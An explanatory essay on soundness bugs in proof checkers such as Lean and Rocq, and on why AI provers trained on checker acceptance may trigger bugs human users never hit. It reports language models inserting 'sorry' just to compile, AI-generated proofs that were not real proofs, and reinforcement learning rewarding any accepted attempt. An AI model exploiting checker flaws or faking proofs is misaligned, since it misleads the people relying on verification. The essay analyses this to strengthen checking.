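# Why large-scale search finds soundness bugs in proof checkers that human users never trigger

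## Proof checkers and soundness bugs

A proof assistant is software in which people or programs write formal proofs that a machine checks. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are the best known. Mathematicians use them for arguments too long or intricate for a referee to follow with confidence, and engineers use them to prove that software does what its designers want. *Introduction and Contents*, the opening of Rocq's reference manual, names two flagship projects, a verified C compiler called CompCert and a machine check of the proof of the four colour theorem. Lean's community library, Mathlib, held 266,437 theorems in March 2026, according to *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Freer and Subramanian (2026).

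The kernel of a proof assistant is the program that makes the final decision to accept or reject a proof, and like any program it can have bugs. A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of something that does not follow from its logic. People who find one usually demonstrate it with an accepted proof of False, the statement that is false by definition. Every other statement follows from False, so a checker that accepts one such proof can be made to accept a proof of anything.

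### One small theorem

Take the claim that if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold. A Lean user can state and prove it in two lines:

```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  exact ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line declares two propositions, gives the name h to the assumption that both hold, and states the goal after the colon. The word "by" introduces tactics, which are commands that build a proof. The only tactic here supplies the right half of h followed by the left half.

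None of this text reaches the kernel as it stands. It first goes through the front end, the code that turns what a user writes into the internal form the kernel checks, and which catches many errors on the way. Lean's developers describe the stages in the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*. A parser turns the characters into a syntax tree, macros rewrite convenient notation into plainer notation, and a process called elaboration translates the result into Lean's small core language. Running the tactics is part of elaboration. So is working out what the user left unsaid, for instance that the angle brackets must stand for the rule that builds an "and" statement, because the goal is an "and" statement. Out of this comes the proof term, the complete internal object that the kernel checks as the proof:

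```
fun (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) =>
  @And.intro q p (@And.right p q h) (@And.left p q h)
```

Freer and Subramanian write the same proof in three different styles and get the same term from each.

Lean treats a proposition as a type and a proof of it as an object of that type, so checking a proof amounts to type checking, the same kind of test a compiler uses to reject a program that passes text where a number belongs. To check a proof that p ∧ q implies q ∧ p, the kernel can start with the innermost terms. The assumption h has type p ∧ q, so And.right h has type q and And.left h has type p. When the first two arguments of And.intro are q and p, it requires a proof of q and then a proof of p, and it returns a proof of q ∧ p. The proof supplies And.right h and And.left h in that order, so the whole term has the type "for all p and q, p ∧ q implies q ∧ p".

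The kernel then compares this type with the one the user stated. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, ammkrn's handbook for people who want to write their own checkers, the kernel also checks that the theorem's name is new, that its stated type really is a type, and that every variable is bound. In the comparison, two expressions count as equal if they reduce to the same thing, so the kernel must compute as well as match patterns. It must also enforce the rules for data types that users define. Freer and Subramanian put Lean's kernel at about 8,000 lines of C++, and these tasks presumably account for much of it.

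Suppose the user writes the two halves in the wrong order. The elaborator finds a proof of p where it needs a proof of q and reports an error, and the kernel never receives a term. Suppose instead that the user's text is fine but a buggy tactic assembles the wrong term. The kernel infers type p for an argument that must have type q, and it rejects the proof. So nobody has to trust the tactic, or the person or program that chose it. Freer and Subramanian compare a proof term to a certificate in cryptography. A small verifier checks only the certificate, so the search that produced it can be arbitrarily complicated and unreliable. A careless or dishonest author cannot get a false theorem past the kernel, provided that the kernel applies its rules correctly.

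A student project shows what can happen without that last check. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, from the small teaching proof assistant Peano Lab, describes a 2026 audit of Peano Lab's sibling, Lambda Lab. Four defects together had let the interactive proof builder announce a finished proof of Peirce's law, a principle of classical logic that constructive logic cannot prove. The program had accepted the tactic layer's report of success as final. In the repaired version, a separate checker must verify the complete term against the original goal.

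### Two designs for a kernel

The checker in the example above follows the proof-term design, which goes back to Automath, a language that the Dutch mathematician N.G. de Bruijn conceived in 1968. Geuvers and Nederpelt (2022) call Automath the first theorem prover that actually worked in *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath*. A system with this design builds the low-level proof in full, so that a separate program can check it later. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, quotes Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk's definition of the de Bruijn criterion, which a proof assistant meets if a small program can check its proofs independently. That program stays short even when the proof runs to megabytes. Someone who doesn't trust the supplier of a proof at all can write their own checker, and then needs to trust only that code and the logic.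 Rocq and Lean both work this way.

In 1972, Robin Milner found that proof objects filled the memory of a Stanford computer that could address little more than 1 MB. His next system, Edinburgh LCF, discarded the proof steps and kept only the results. In an LCF kernel, "theorem" is an abstract data type whose values other code can hold and pass around but cannot construct. The only functions that return such values are the rules of inference. To prove q ∧ p from p ∧ q, a tactic would call one function to obtain the theorem that p ∧ q follows from p ∧ q, two more to extract q and p from it, and another to join them in the new order. The programming language's type system prevents tactics from creating a theorem any other way. Isabelle belongs to this family. Paulson, who favours the design, acknowledges that a sceptic has to trust the kernel, because the system produces no certificate that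 another program could check.

A wrong inference function makes an LCF kernel unsound, just as a wrong checking rule does for a proof-term kernel. But a proof-term system leaves the bad proof term on disk, so a better checker can still catch it a year later.

### How a term reaches the kernel

Most terms that reach the kernel come from ordinary source code, and the front end determines their form. Lean's core language, for example, has no recursive definitions, so the elaborator translates those in the source code into simpler primitives that are certain to terminate, and the kernel contains no termination checker. A kernel that checks only the elaborator's output receives a narrow and rather well-behaved sample of the terms its input language allows.

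Lean also lets users write new tactics and commands in Lean itself, as programs called metaprograms. A metaprogram can build a core-language expression and submit it to the kernel as a declaration without any source text, so the elaborator has no chance to reject it. The kernel still checks the declaration, but the metaprogram runs in the same process as the kernel, and Lean's developers acknowledge that a contrived one can add unchecked values to the store of accepted theorems. They supply a tool, lean4checker, that replays the stored theorems through the kernel to catch this. The Lean Language Reference's notes for *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describe a kernel bug, fixed in July 2026, that only a metaprogram running in the kernel's process could exploit. The developers judged that the bug gave an attacker no new capability.

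The remaining route is through a file, in which an exporter writes declarations in the kernel's language for a checker to read back in. The checker may share no code with Lean. Nobody has to trust the exporter, since the checker tests whatever the file contains, but the file can contain anything that fits the format, including declarations that no front end would produce. The safest procedure that Lean's developers recommend uses their tool comparator, which builds a suspect proof in a sandbox, exports it, rechecks it outside the sandbox and confirms that the theorem matches a trusted copy of the statement. This prevents tampering with the process, but the kernel still has to check the term correctly. Six days after the first July fix, the developers repaired a different kernel bug that an attacker could exploit even through comparator, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2*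 (2026).

### What a soundness bug is not

Proof assistants go wrong in other ways, and users often report these as soundness bugs.

A checker can also fail in the opposite direction, by rejecting a valid proof or running forever on it. This is called an incompleteness bug, a term unrelated here to Gödel's theorems. Lean has some behaviour of this kind by design. Its equality test can accept that a equals b and that b equals c but fail to accept that a equals c, and a crafted term can make the type checker run forever. Neither behaviour lets a false theorem through, but users notice both because they lose time.

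The logic itself may be inconsistent, in which case even a flawless kernel would accept a proof of False because the rules allow one. Mario Carneiro proved that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory is consistent together with some additional axioms about very large infinite sets that most set theorists regard as safe. His theorem covers the written rules and does not show that 8,000 lines of C++ implement them correctly. According to *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024), nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its whole release history. The Lean 4 developers extended the kernel, largely for speed, with big-number arithmetic, a richer class of data types and other features. These extensions introduced some soundness bugs and went beyond the theory that the consistency proof had covered.

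Another way to obtain a false theorem is to assume it. Lean has a keyword, sorry, that lets users leave gaps in a proof while they work. Lean turns each gap into an axiom, and users can also declare their own axioms. A kernel that accepts a theorem resting on a false axiom is working correctly. Users can guard against such theorems by having Lean list the axioms behind a theorem. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, names the three acceptable ones. Freer and Subramanian warn that language models will insert sorry, or use a similar workaround, just to get their code to compile.

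No kernel can detect a correct proof of the wrong statement. Mathlib has a theorem giving the derivative of x to the power p as p times x to the power p − 1, with no conditions on x or p. Yet the square root function (p = ½) has no derivative at zero. The theorem holds there because Mathlib defines a derivative that does not exist to be 0, and the right-hand side is also 0 by convention. Anyone who read the theorem as a claim about slopes would be misled, even though the checker worked correctly. ammkrn mentions that malicious authors could mislead readers deliberately by changing a definition that lies too deep for a referee to look at, or by using look-alike characters so that an altered definition displays as the familiar one. Paulson considers wrong definitions and statements the most important worry, ahead of the correctness of the checker, and he is probably right about proofs that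 people write in good faith.

### Proofs from an untrusted author

The separation between author and checker has attracted people who work on the safety of advanced AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to supply a quantitative guarantee built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier establishes that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. In one of their nearer-term examples, an AI system translates a program from C into Rust and has to prove that the two versions do the same thing, but the AI itself can remain a black box.

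They rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is at level 1, and automated fuzzing, or testing with very many generated inputs, is at levels 4 and 5. A formal proof reaches level 9, which they consider enough, and level 10 also requires that a person can read the proof. They argue that finding a proof is much harder than checking one, and that a few hundred lines of human-written code suffice for the check, so people need to understand only those lines. Computer security has an older, similar scheme called proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a proof that it is safe to run. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues reduce the trusted part of that scheme to the logic, the definition of "safe" and the checker.

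A proof checker for a simple logic can realistically be a few hundred lines long. Peano Lab's checker for basic arithmetic is 234 lines. Lean's kernel is well over ten times the size Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind, and it has already had soundness bugs.

Their argument against testing also applies, in part, to proof checkers. They point out that evaluators spent months testing ChatGPT before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day, and that an adversary may always be better than testers at finding dangerous inputs. A kernel has the advantage of being far smaller than a language model and having a precise definition of correct behaviour. But unless someone has proved the kernel correct, confidence in it rests largely on tests and on years of use in which nothing went wrong. Carneiro doubts that tests help much, because soundness bugs are rare and tend to occur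 where the developer never considered an error possible.

During the years without incident, people wrote most of the proofs and had no reason to look for flaws. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training the AI that writes proofs by reinforcement learning on the attempts that the checker accepts. If the checker wrongly accepts an attempt, the training rewards it just as it would a valid proof. Lean's developers already class unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious", along with code written to exploit bugs. This caution rests on the claim that rare kernel flaws, harmless for years in ordinary use, begin to matter once a powerful optimizer writes the proofs.

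## Why one contradiction lets a checker certify any statement

In standard logic, any statement follows from a contradiction. Logicians call this the principle of explosion. If someone has proved both P and not-P, they can also prove any statement Q.

1. P. (Assumed.)
2. Not P. (Assumed.)
3. P or Q. (From line 1, since an "or" statement holds whenever one of its halves does.)
4. Q. (From lines 2 and 3, since line 2 rules out the first half of line 3.)

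Q can be unrelated to P. If P is a claim about the number 7, Q can be the Riemann hypothesis, and running the same four lines again with the hypothesis's negation as Q proves that the hypothesis is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) credits William of Soissons with discovering the argument in the twelfth century. Nobody in antiquity seems to have endorsed the principle, and it became standard only when logic became mathematical in the late nineteenth century.

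### A type with no constructors

Lean reaches the same result in fewer steps. Users define most types in Lean by listing constructors, the basic ways of building a value. An "and" statement has one constructor, And.intro from the swapping example, while an "or" statement has two, one for each half. The Lean Language Reference's *Truth* defines False as the proposition with no constructors, so a proof of it can come only from contradictory assumptions.

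Each such type also has an eliminator, a rule for using its values. To prove a conclusion C from a value of the type, you need a proof of C for every constructor that could have built the value. For example, proving C from "p or q" requires proving it once from p and once from q. False has no constructors, so there are no cases to prove, and the eliminator turns a proof of False directly into C. In Lean this rule is False.elim, and C can be any proposition, or even an ordinary type such as the type of numbers.

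Lean treats "not P" as a function that would turn a proof of P into a proof of False. If hp is a proof of P and hnp is a proof of not-P, then applying hnp to hp gives a proof of False, and explosion takes one line:

```
theorem explosion (P Q : Prop) (hp : P) (hnp : ¬P) : Q := False.elim (hnp hp)
```

The older derivation depends on the same rule. To justify line 4 in Lean, a user splits "P or Q" into two cases. If Q holds, the proof is immediate. If P holds, the user has both P and not-P, which gives False, and needs False.elim to derive Q.

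The rule that anything follows from False is sound, and people use it constantly to dismiss cases that cannot arise. The Lean Language Reference gives the example of a function that returns "Small" for numbers below 11, "Large" for numbers above 13 and "Odd" for any remaining odd number. Only 12 is left, so a further branch for numbers other than 12 can never be reached, and `False.elim` fills it. In a correct kernel with a consistent logic, the rule never does more than this, because nobody can prove False without first assuming something contradictory. But if a bug makes the kernel accept some term `bad` as an unconditional proof of False, then the kernel will also accept `False.elim bad` as a proof of any theorem. It applies `False.elim` correctly each time, and its only mistake is accepting `bad`.

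### From a small mistake to False

A bug rarely gives a direct proof of False. More often the kernel makes a narrower mistake, and the proof has to use that mistake to derive False.

Suppose a flaw in the equality test makes Lean's kernel treat the types Unit and Bool as the same, although Unit has one value and Bool has two, true and false. The kernel then accepts a value of either type where it requires the other. It is easy to prove that any two values of Unit are equal, and the kernel will now let a user apply this theorem to the two values of Bool, which gives true = false. A function that sends true to 0 and false to 1 must give equal outputs for equal inputs, so 0 = 1. Another function sends 0 to the proposition True and every other number to the proposition False. Since 0 = 1, True and False are the same proposition, and the trivial proof of True is also a proof of False.

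A single arithmetic error leads to a contradiction in the same way. Suppose the Lean kernel's code for big-number arithmetic gives a wrong answer for exactly one product, a × b. A user can have the kernel confirm the wrong value, then compute a × (b − 1) + a, which avoids the faulty case and must equal a × b by the ordinary laws of arithmetic. The two answers differ, so the user has proved that two different numbers are equal. Subtracting the smaller from both sides leaves 0 = d for some positive d, and the function from the last example turns that into a proof of False.

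In both cases the kernel accepts a statement that the logic can refute. A bug that never leads it to do so cannot be used to prove every statement. Suppose the kernel wrongly treats Bool as the same type as Coin, whose two values are heads and tails. It will then accept a proof that the two types are equal, which does not follow from Lean's rules, so this is a soundness bug by the definition used here. But Lean's rules do not refute the equality either. Both types can be interpreted as the same two-element set, and everything the faulty kernel accepts is true under that interpretation, so it cannot be made to accept a proof of 0 = 1. A bug is also harmless if the kernel skips a check that its other checks make redundant, or if the mistake can occur only under contradictory assumptions, from which every statement is provable anyway.

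It is hard to be sure that a given bug belongs in this group, because developers who try for a week to derive False and fail may have missed a derivation. A convincing argument needs an interpretation like the one for Bool and Coin, in which every accepted statement is true. If a kernel does far more than its written rules allow, perhaps nobody can supply one.

### Why rarity does not limit the damage

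Most software bugs damage only the results that pass through them. If a spreadsheet program has a bug in one rounding function, the cells that use that function are wrong and the rest are right. A user who never needs the function can ignore the bug, and a developer can reasonably give it a low priority if hardly anyone needs it. (Security flaws are an exception, since one obscure flaw in an operating system may be enough to take over the whole machine.)

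A soundness bug that yields a proof of False lets anyone who knows about it prove any statement, even if people are very unlikely to trigger it by accident. Suppose that a proof language has ten symbols, and that only one term of 500 symbols or fewer triggers the bug. Someone who wrote out 500 symbols at random would have one chance in 10⁵⁰⁰ of hitting it. Yet if that term gives a proof of False, every statement Q has an accepted proof only about 500 symbols longer than Q itself, made up of False.elim, Q and the term. The extra length does not depend on how hard Q is to prove, or on whether Q is true.

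A theorem in Mathlib whose proof never uses the bug still follows from the axioms, and a repaired kernel will accept it again. But the bug makes the checker's acceptance weaker evidence that a statement follows from the axioms, especially for a reader who knows nothing about how the author found the proof.

### Gödel's ontological argument

A contradiction can also come in through the axioms, as it did in a short argument that many people had read.

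In spring 1970 the logician Kurt Gödel showed his colleague Dana Scott some notes for a proof that God exists. Scott mentioned a slightly modified version in a Princeton seminar without Gödel's permission, and it spread. Gödel's own manuscript, dated 1970, later turned up among his papers. The argument uses modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, and takes one notion, that of a "positive" property, as undefined. One property entails another if, necessarily, whatever has the first has the second. The parts that matter here are two definitions and three axioms:

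- An essence of a thing is a property that entails every property the thing has.
- A thing has necessary existence if each of its essences necessarily belongs to something.
- Of any property and its negation, exactly one is positive.
- Any property that a positive property entails is itself positive.
- Necessary existence is positive.

Nothing can be different from itself, so the property of being different from oneself entails every property, because there can be no counterexample. Gödel's definition therefore makes it an essence of everything. A thing has necessary existence only if each of its essences must belong to something, and this one can't. So nothing can have necessary existence, which means that necessary existence entails being different from oneself. Necessary existence is positive, so being different from oneself is positive too. But being different from oneself entails its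 own negation, so the negation is also positive, which contradicts the axiom that only one of the two can be.

This version of the argument leaves out possible worlds from which no world is possible. Benzmüller (2026), in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, handles them separately and finds that the contradiction needs only the three axioms and the existence of at least one world. His Lean development contains a theorem whose statement is `False`, and Lean's kernel accepts it because the axioms imply it.

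Scott's version adds a clause requiring that a thing actually have its essences. This blocks the derivation, since nothing has the impossible property. *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument* (Benzmüller and Scott, 2025) reports that Scott added the clause because it seemed natural, and did not know that it prevented an inconsistency. Nitpick, a program that searches for small models, found a model of Scott's version with one world and one God-like being. Axioms that have a model cannot lead to a contradiction, so Scott's version is consistent.

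Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* that LEO-II, an automated theorem prover, found the inconsistency in 2013, about four decades after the argument became known. Such provers typically add the negation of their goal to the axioms and search for a contradiction. If the axioms already contradict each other, the search can succeed whatever the goal is. The key step in LEO-II's proof was a crude substitution that Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2019) call "blind-guessing" in *Computer Science and Metaphysics*. Where the definition of essence refers to an arbitrary property, LEO-II substituted the property of being different from oneself, without deriving that choice from the rest of the problem. A philosopher who reads the word "essence" has little reason to try that property. People then took a long time to understand LEO-II's output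 and verify it by rebuilding the refutation in Isabelle.

Even a flaw weaker than a contradiction can make proofs easy to find. One step of Gödel's argument is that if a God-like being possibly exists, then one necessarily exists. The proof in his manuscript relies on a symmetry between possible worlds. With the faulty definition of essence, automated provers found a proof that needs only the assumption that every world is possible relative to itself. Benzmüller explains that the impossible essence already refutes the "if" part, which makes the whole conditional trivially true. When Benzmüller and Scott repaired the definition and dropped symmetry, their tools found neither a proof nor a counterexample. The earlier proof therefore depended on the defect and was no evidence for the reasoning Gödel had in mind.

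The flaw did not go entirely unnoticed for forty years. The philosopher Robert Adams had noticed that a property nothing can have would count as an essence of everything, and that unwelcome conclusions followed, though he did not point out that the axioms were inconsistent. Many commentators had probably never examined Gödel's definition closely, since Scott's version was the one that spread. Still, a fairly simple search was the first to find the contradiction in a short, much-discussed text by a great logician.

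### Would a different logic contain the damage?

Someone might blame explosion, the principle that a contradiction entails every statement, and argue that a better logic would not have it. Logics without explosion are called paraconsistent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a range of them.

One of the simplest, known as LP, gives each statement one of three values: true, false, or both. An inference is valid if the conclusion is at least partly true (true or both) whenever all the premises are. Let P have the value "both" and let Q be false. Then not-P and "P or Q" are also "both". All the premises of line 4 in the derivation above are at least partly true, but Q is not, so line 4 is invalid and explosion fails. A serious drawback is that LP also invalidates the rule that takes us from P and "if P then Q" to Q. Relevant logics keep that rule for a stricter kind of "if",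 under which P can imply Q as a matter of logic only if the two share a component statement, but they also have to give up line 4.

Paraconsistent logics keep a contradiction among assumptions from proving every statement, which makes them useful in computing. A large database will contain conflicting entries, and no general procedure can find all the contradictions, so it makes sense to reason about the data in a logic where one bad entry doesn't produce spurious answers to unrelated queries. Similarly, someone using such a logic with Gödel's 1970 axioms would have to accept a contradiction about positive properties, but not a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

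Paraconsistent logic is much less useful when the checker itself is faulty. A kernel that fails to follow its rules can make mistakes whatever those rules are. A paraconsistent kernel that confuses two statements will accept a proof of the true one as a proof of the false one, without deriving a contradiction. Some errors also spread without explosion. If a kernel accepts 0 = 1, a user can multiply both sides by any number n and get 0 = n, so all numbers are equal. Any claim that some quantity stays at or below a limit then follows by substitution, without using False.elim.

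Even without False.elim, a proof of False in Lean would be enough to prove every negative statement. A proof of "not Q" is a function that turns any proof of Q into a proof of False. Someone who already has a proof of False can write a function that ignores its input and returns that proof, which proves "not Q" for every Q. Safety claims are very often negative, such as "the program never writes outside its memory" or "the controller never opens both valves at once", so they would still be provable.

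Paraconsistent logic might still limit which false statements an attacker can prove from a given bug, which helps if it rules out the one they want. But people usually rely on a checker for a particular claim. If a checker wrongly accepts a proof that the Rust translation in Dalrymple and colleagues' example matches the C original, the operator installs the wrong program, even if the checker would reject a proof of 0 = 1.

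## How human-written and machine-searched proofs differ as inputs

Years of trouble-free use are evidence that a proof checker correctly handles the kinds of proofs people have submitted. How well that evidence applies to machine-searched proofs depends on how similar they are to the human-written ones.

For any one bug, let T be its trigger set, meaning all the inputs that would set it off. An input distribution gives the likelihood of each kind of input reaching the checker from a given source of proofs. Let H be the distribution for proofs that people write. Let S be the distribution for a search process, which is any procedure that produces many candidates and keeps those that pass a test. AI provers, the systems that write formal proofs and earn their score when the checker accepts them, are search processes. The bug then has two probabilities:

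- p_H is the chance that one proof from H lies in T.
- p_S is the chance that one proof from S lies in T.

In the last section's example, the kernel gets exactly one product wrong. A person proving theorems in topology will almost certainly never multiply those two numbers, so p_H is practically zero. A search process that has come across the product and learned that it helps may put it in every proof, so p_S could be close to 1.

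If no input is more than M times as likely under S as under H, then p_S is at most M × p_H, so a small p_H limits p_S when M is small enough. But no such M exists if the search produces even one kind of input that people never write. Estimating M would also take data about very rare inputs, which hardly anyone has.

### Why people rarely hit a trigger set

Nearly everything that people submit passes through the front end, which sends the kernel only a narrow range of terms. AI provers mostly write ordinary source text too, so the front end limits what reaches the kernel in the same way, unless their environment lets them write metaprograms or submit terms in a file.

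The front end also has bugs, which odd input can trigger. In *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?*, a thread on the Rocq forum, one participant explains that a sufficiently strange term can make Rocq's pretyper, the counterpart of Lean's elaborator, malfunction. The pretyper shares memory with the kernel, and if it corrupts that memory, the kernel's acceptance of a proof is no longer evidence that the proof is correct. Another participant thought that Rocq's separate checking program avoids this problem.

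Library habits also help keep human users from triggering soundness bugs. People who write Lean proofs reuse Mathlib's lemmas, copy its style and rely on a fairly small set of familiar tactics. An AI prover trained on Mathlib picks up much of this, but reinforcement learning then rewards whatever the checker accepts, and no reviewer objects to odd choices.

Niels Voss listed earlier incidents in a discussion among Lean users about how to judge proofs from outsiders and AI systems (Rute 2025, *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*). In April 2025, Wang Jingting noticed that some of the proofs published with DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI prover, were not actual proofs. They used `apply?`, a command that searches the library for a lemma that fits the goal. In Lean 4.9.0, a front-end bug sometimes made the command fill the gap with the placeholder `sorry`, without any warning, when its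 search failed. The kernel behaved correctly, and listing the axioms would have exposed the gap.

Human users could easily have missed this bug for years. They normally run `apply?` and then replace it with the lemma it suggests, so a finished human proof seldom contains the command. The Lean developers apparently fixed the bug by accident in a later version.

Another case on Voss's list involves `native_decide`, a tactic that relies on Lean's compiler to evaluate a claim instead of having the kernel check it. Lean users have repeatedly proved False with it, and a theorem that uses it depends on an axiom beyond the standard three. Harmonic, a company that builds AI provers, used the tactic in the proofs it announced for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kim Morrison reviewed each use by hand and concluded they were fine, though a bit scary. Mathematicians who write for Mathlib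 have less occasion to use the tactic.

People also want others to read their proofs, so they split long arguments into lemmas with sensible names and remove detours. This probably keeps the terms that reach the kernel fairly small. This protection weakens most obviously with AI provers, which have no reason to make proofs readable unless someone asks them to.

Finally, people mostly try to prove statements they have some reason to believe. A true statement usually has a valid proof, and the person has an idea of how it might go. An AI prover attempts whatever statement it receives, and some of these are false. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives several examples of AI systems mistranslating mathematical statements into Lean, which can easily turn a theorem into a falsehood. In a consistent logic, a false statement has no valid proof, so any proof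 of it that the checker accepts must exploit a fault or a bad axiom. A person who proved something absurd would be alarmed and report it, whereas an AI prover would be rewarded for the proof.

In the discussion that Rute opened, Timothy Chow suggested treating such a system as its own kind of adversary, one that has no malicious intentions but is good at finding and exploiting subtle bugs. He contrasted it with a government trying to pass off a weak cipher as secure, and with people who refuse to admit they might be wrong.

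### What a clean record measures

Suppose 200,000 human theorems have gone through a kernel and none has hit a trigger set. This gives an upper limit on p_H. If each proof independently has chance p of hitting one, the chance that n proofs all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance is at least 5% only when pn is at most ln 20, or about 3. So with 95% confidence, p is at most 3/n, a bound statisticians call the rule of three.

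For 200,000 theorems the limit is 1.5 in 100,000. Freer and Subramanian counted 266,437 theorems in Mathlib in March 2026, which lowers the limit to about 1.1 in 100,000.

Even for human proofs, this figure is less reliable than it looks. The same contributors prove Mathlib's theorems with the same tactics, so the theorems are not independent trials, and the effective number of trials is smaller than the count. A bug can also go unnoticed if the statement being proved happens to be true, because nobody has a reason to question the result. Rechecking with a different program helps catch such bugs, and Carneiro reports that Lean4Lean, his separate checker, can verify all of Mathlib. However, this would not expose a mistake common to both checkers.

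The larger limitation is that the calculation assumes new proofs come from the same distribution as the old ones, so it gives no bound on p_S. A million more Mathlib theorems would lower the upper bound on p_H to about 2 in a million, but p_S could still be anything from 0 to 1.

The same caution applies to the clean record of Lean 3. Either its kernel had very few bugs, or it had some that its users never came close to triggering. We can't tell which from the record alone, but Carneiro's account of what happened next offers some evidence for both.

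Lean 4's developers introduced soundness bugs when they added features to the kernel, including nested inductive types (types whose constructors can take, for example, a list of values of the type being defined) and primitive projections (built-in operations for extracting a field from a structure). This suggests that Lean 3's soundness record was partly due to its simpler kernel.

Carneiro also found a soundness bug in the Lean 4 kernel while developing Lean4Lean, in May 2025 according to Voss's list. He found it by trying to prove parts of a checker correct, and ordinary use had apparently not revealed it. So a kernel can check a very large library without any visible problem and still contain a soundness bug.

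According to Carneiro, tests seldom cover an error that the developer never considered. Human proofs probably have the same gap, because developers and users share a sense of what a reasonable term looks like and spend little time on unreasonable ones.

Bugs also cluster in particular features. According to the Rocq forum thread, modules have accounted for a large share of Rocq's soundness problems, and most of the bugs that users associate with its fast evaluators came from primitive types (built-in types for things like machine numbers) rather than from the evaluators. A proof that never uses modules cannot hit a bug that needs them, so p_H and p_S for such a bug depend heavily on how often each source uses modules. Combining features in ways that no library author would choose could also raise p_S, even if each feature is familiar by itself.

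### Proofs that nobody has read

By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were writing Lean proofs far longer than any person could read.

In early September, Anthropic published a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand* reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in eleven days and proved 30,300 intermediate theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,500. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a community effort to formalise the same theorem, compiled the code and checked it himself. The theorem was already established, so a kernel bug could have invalidated only the formal proof.

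The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In September, OpenAI made a new claim about them, announcing a proof that their solutions can blow up, meaning that some quantity becomes infinite in finite time. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI formalised its results fully in Lean, and that researchers now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written it up in a form others can follow.

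Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, told Superinteressante in *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that the Lean code runs to hundreds of thousands of lines and that members of the community checked it successfully with checkers they had built themselves. The remaining dispute is mostly about what the code proves. Mathematicians disagree on whether the result answers the original question, and Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. If they are right, refereeing the written argument does not provide a second check on the formal proof, so confidence in the formal proof has to come from the checkers and from scrutiny of the Lean statement.

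The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. At first there was only Lean code, with no written argument. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives its size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files.

Eight days earlier, Buzzard had posted four questions to ask of any AI-generated Lean proof: whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it relies on a bug in the kernel (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The fourth is a sensible question about the output of a search, though it would have seemed rather paranoid for a colleague's proof.

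On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities jointly certified the proof. They checked an exported copy so that malicious code in the source files could not interfere (Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Lean's kernel and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled every file, ran his own checks, and found that the proof uses only the three standard axioms.

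Shorter proofs followed within days. According to *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an article on the site Techno-Science, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce one version of about 300,000 lines and another of about 76,000. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the compact version on 26 November, and his tools found no errors. Alpöge had already admitted that the original code contained many unnecessary developments, and that he had been joking about a written version of over 250,000 pages.

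The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided by early December whether to award its $1 million prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Fields medallist James Maynard pointed out that no human yet fully understood the proof. Rubinstein's account of its ideas had reached 265 pages and still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results.

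So the evidence that the proof is valid is strong and comes almost entirely from checkers. The length of the original is also a small point in its favour. As the last section showed, someone with a proof of False can prove any theorem in a few extra symbols, so a prover that had one would not have needed 17 million lines. That argument doesn't rule out a narrower fault at one step in one of the 175,187 files, where nobody would notice it by reading. A much shorter rewrite that passes the same checks makes such a fault less likely, although the rewrite presumably started from the original and could have inherited a bad step.

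The reduction also shows that the length of a machine proof depends little on the theorem. Even allowing for comments and blank lines, which the smaller count leaves out, the first version was well over a hundred times longer than necessary. The search produced the extra lines, and each one gave the kernel more terms that it could check incorrectly.

### How strange are machine proofs?

However, most machine proofs so far look ordinary. The code for the Riemann hypothesis is Lean source text, so it went through the elaborator. Its only direct dependency is Mathlib, its files average about 100 lines, and nobody has reported a trick in them. Rute wrote in December 2025 that AI systems had rarely exploited quirks of Lean up to then, and that legitimate users seemed to be using AI for Lean correctly. If AI provers write proofs like those in their training data, p_S may be close to p_H for most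 bugs.

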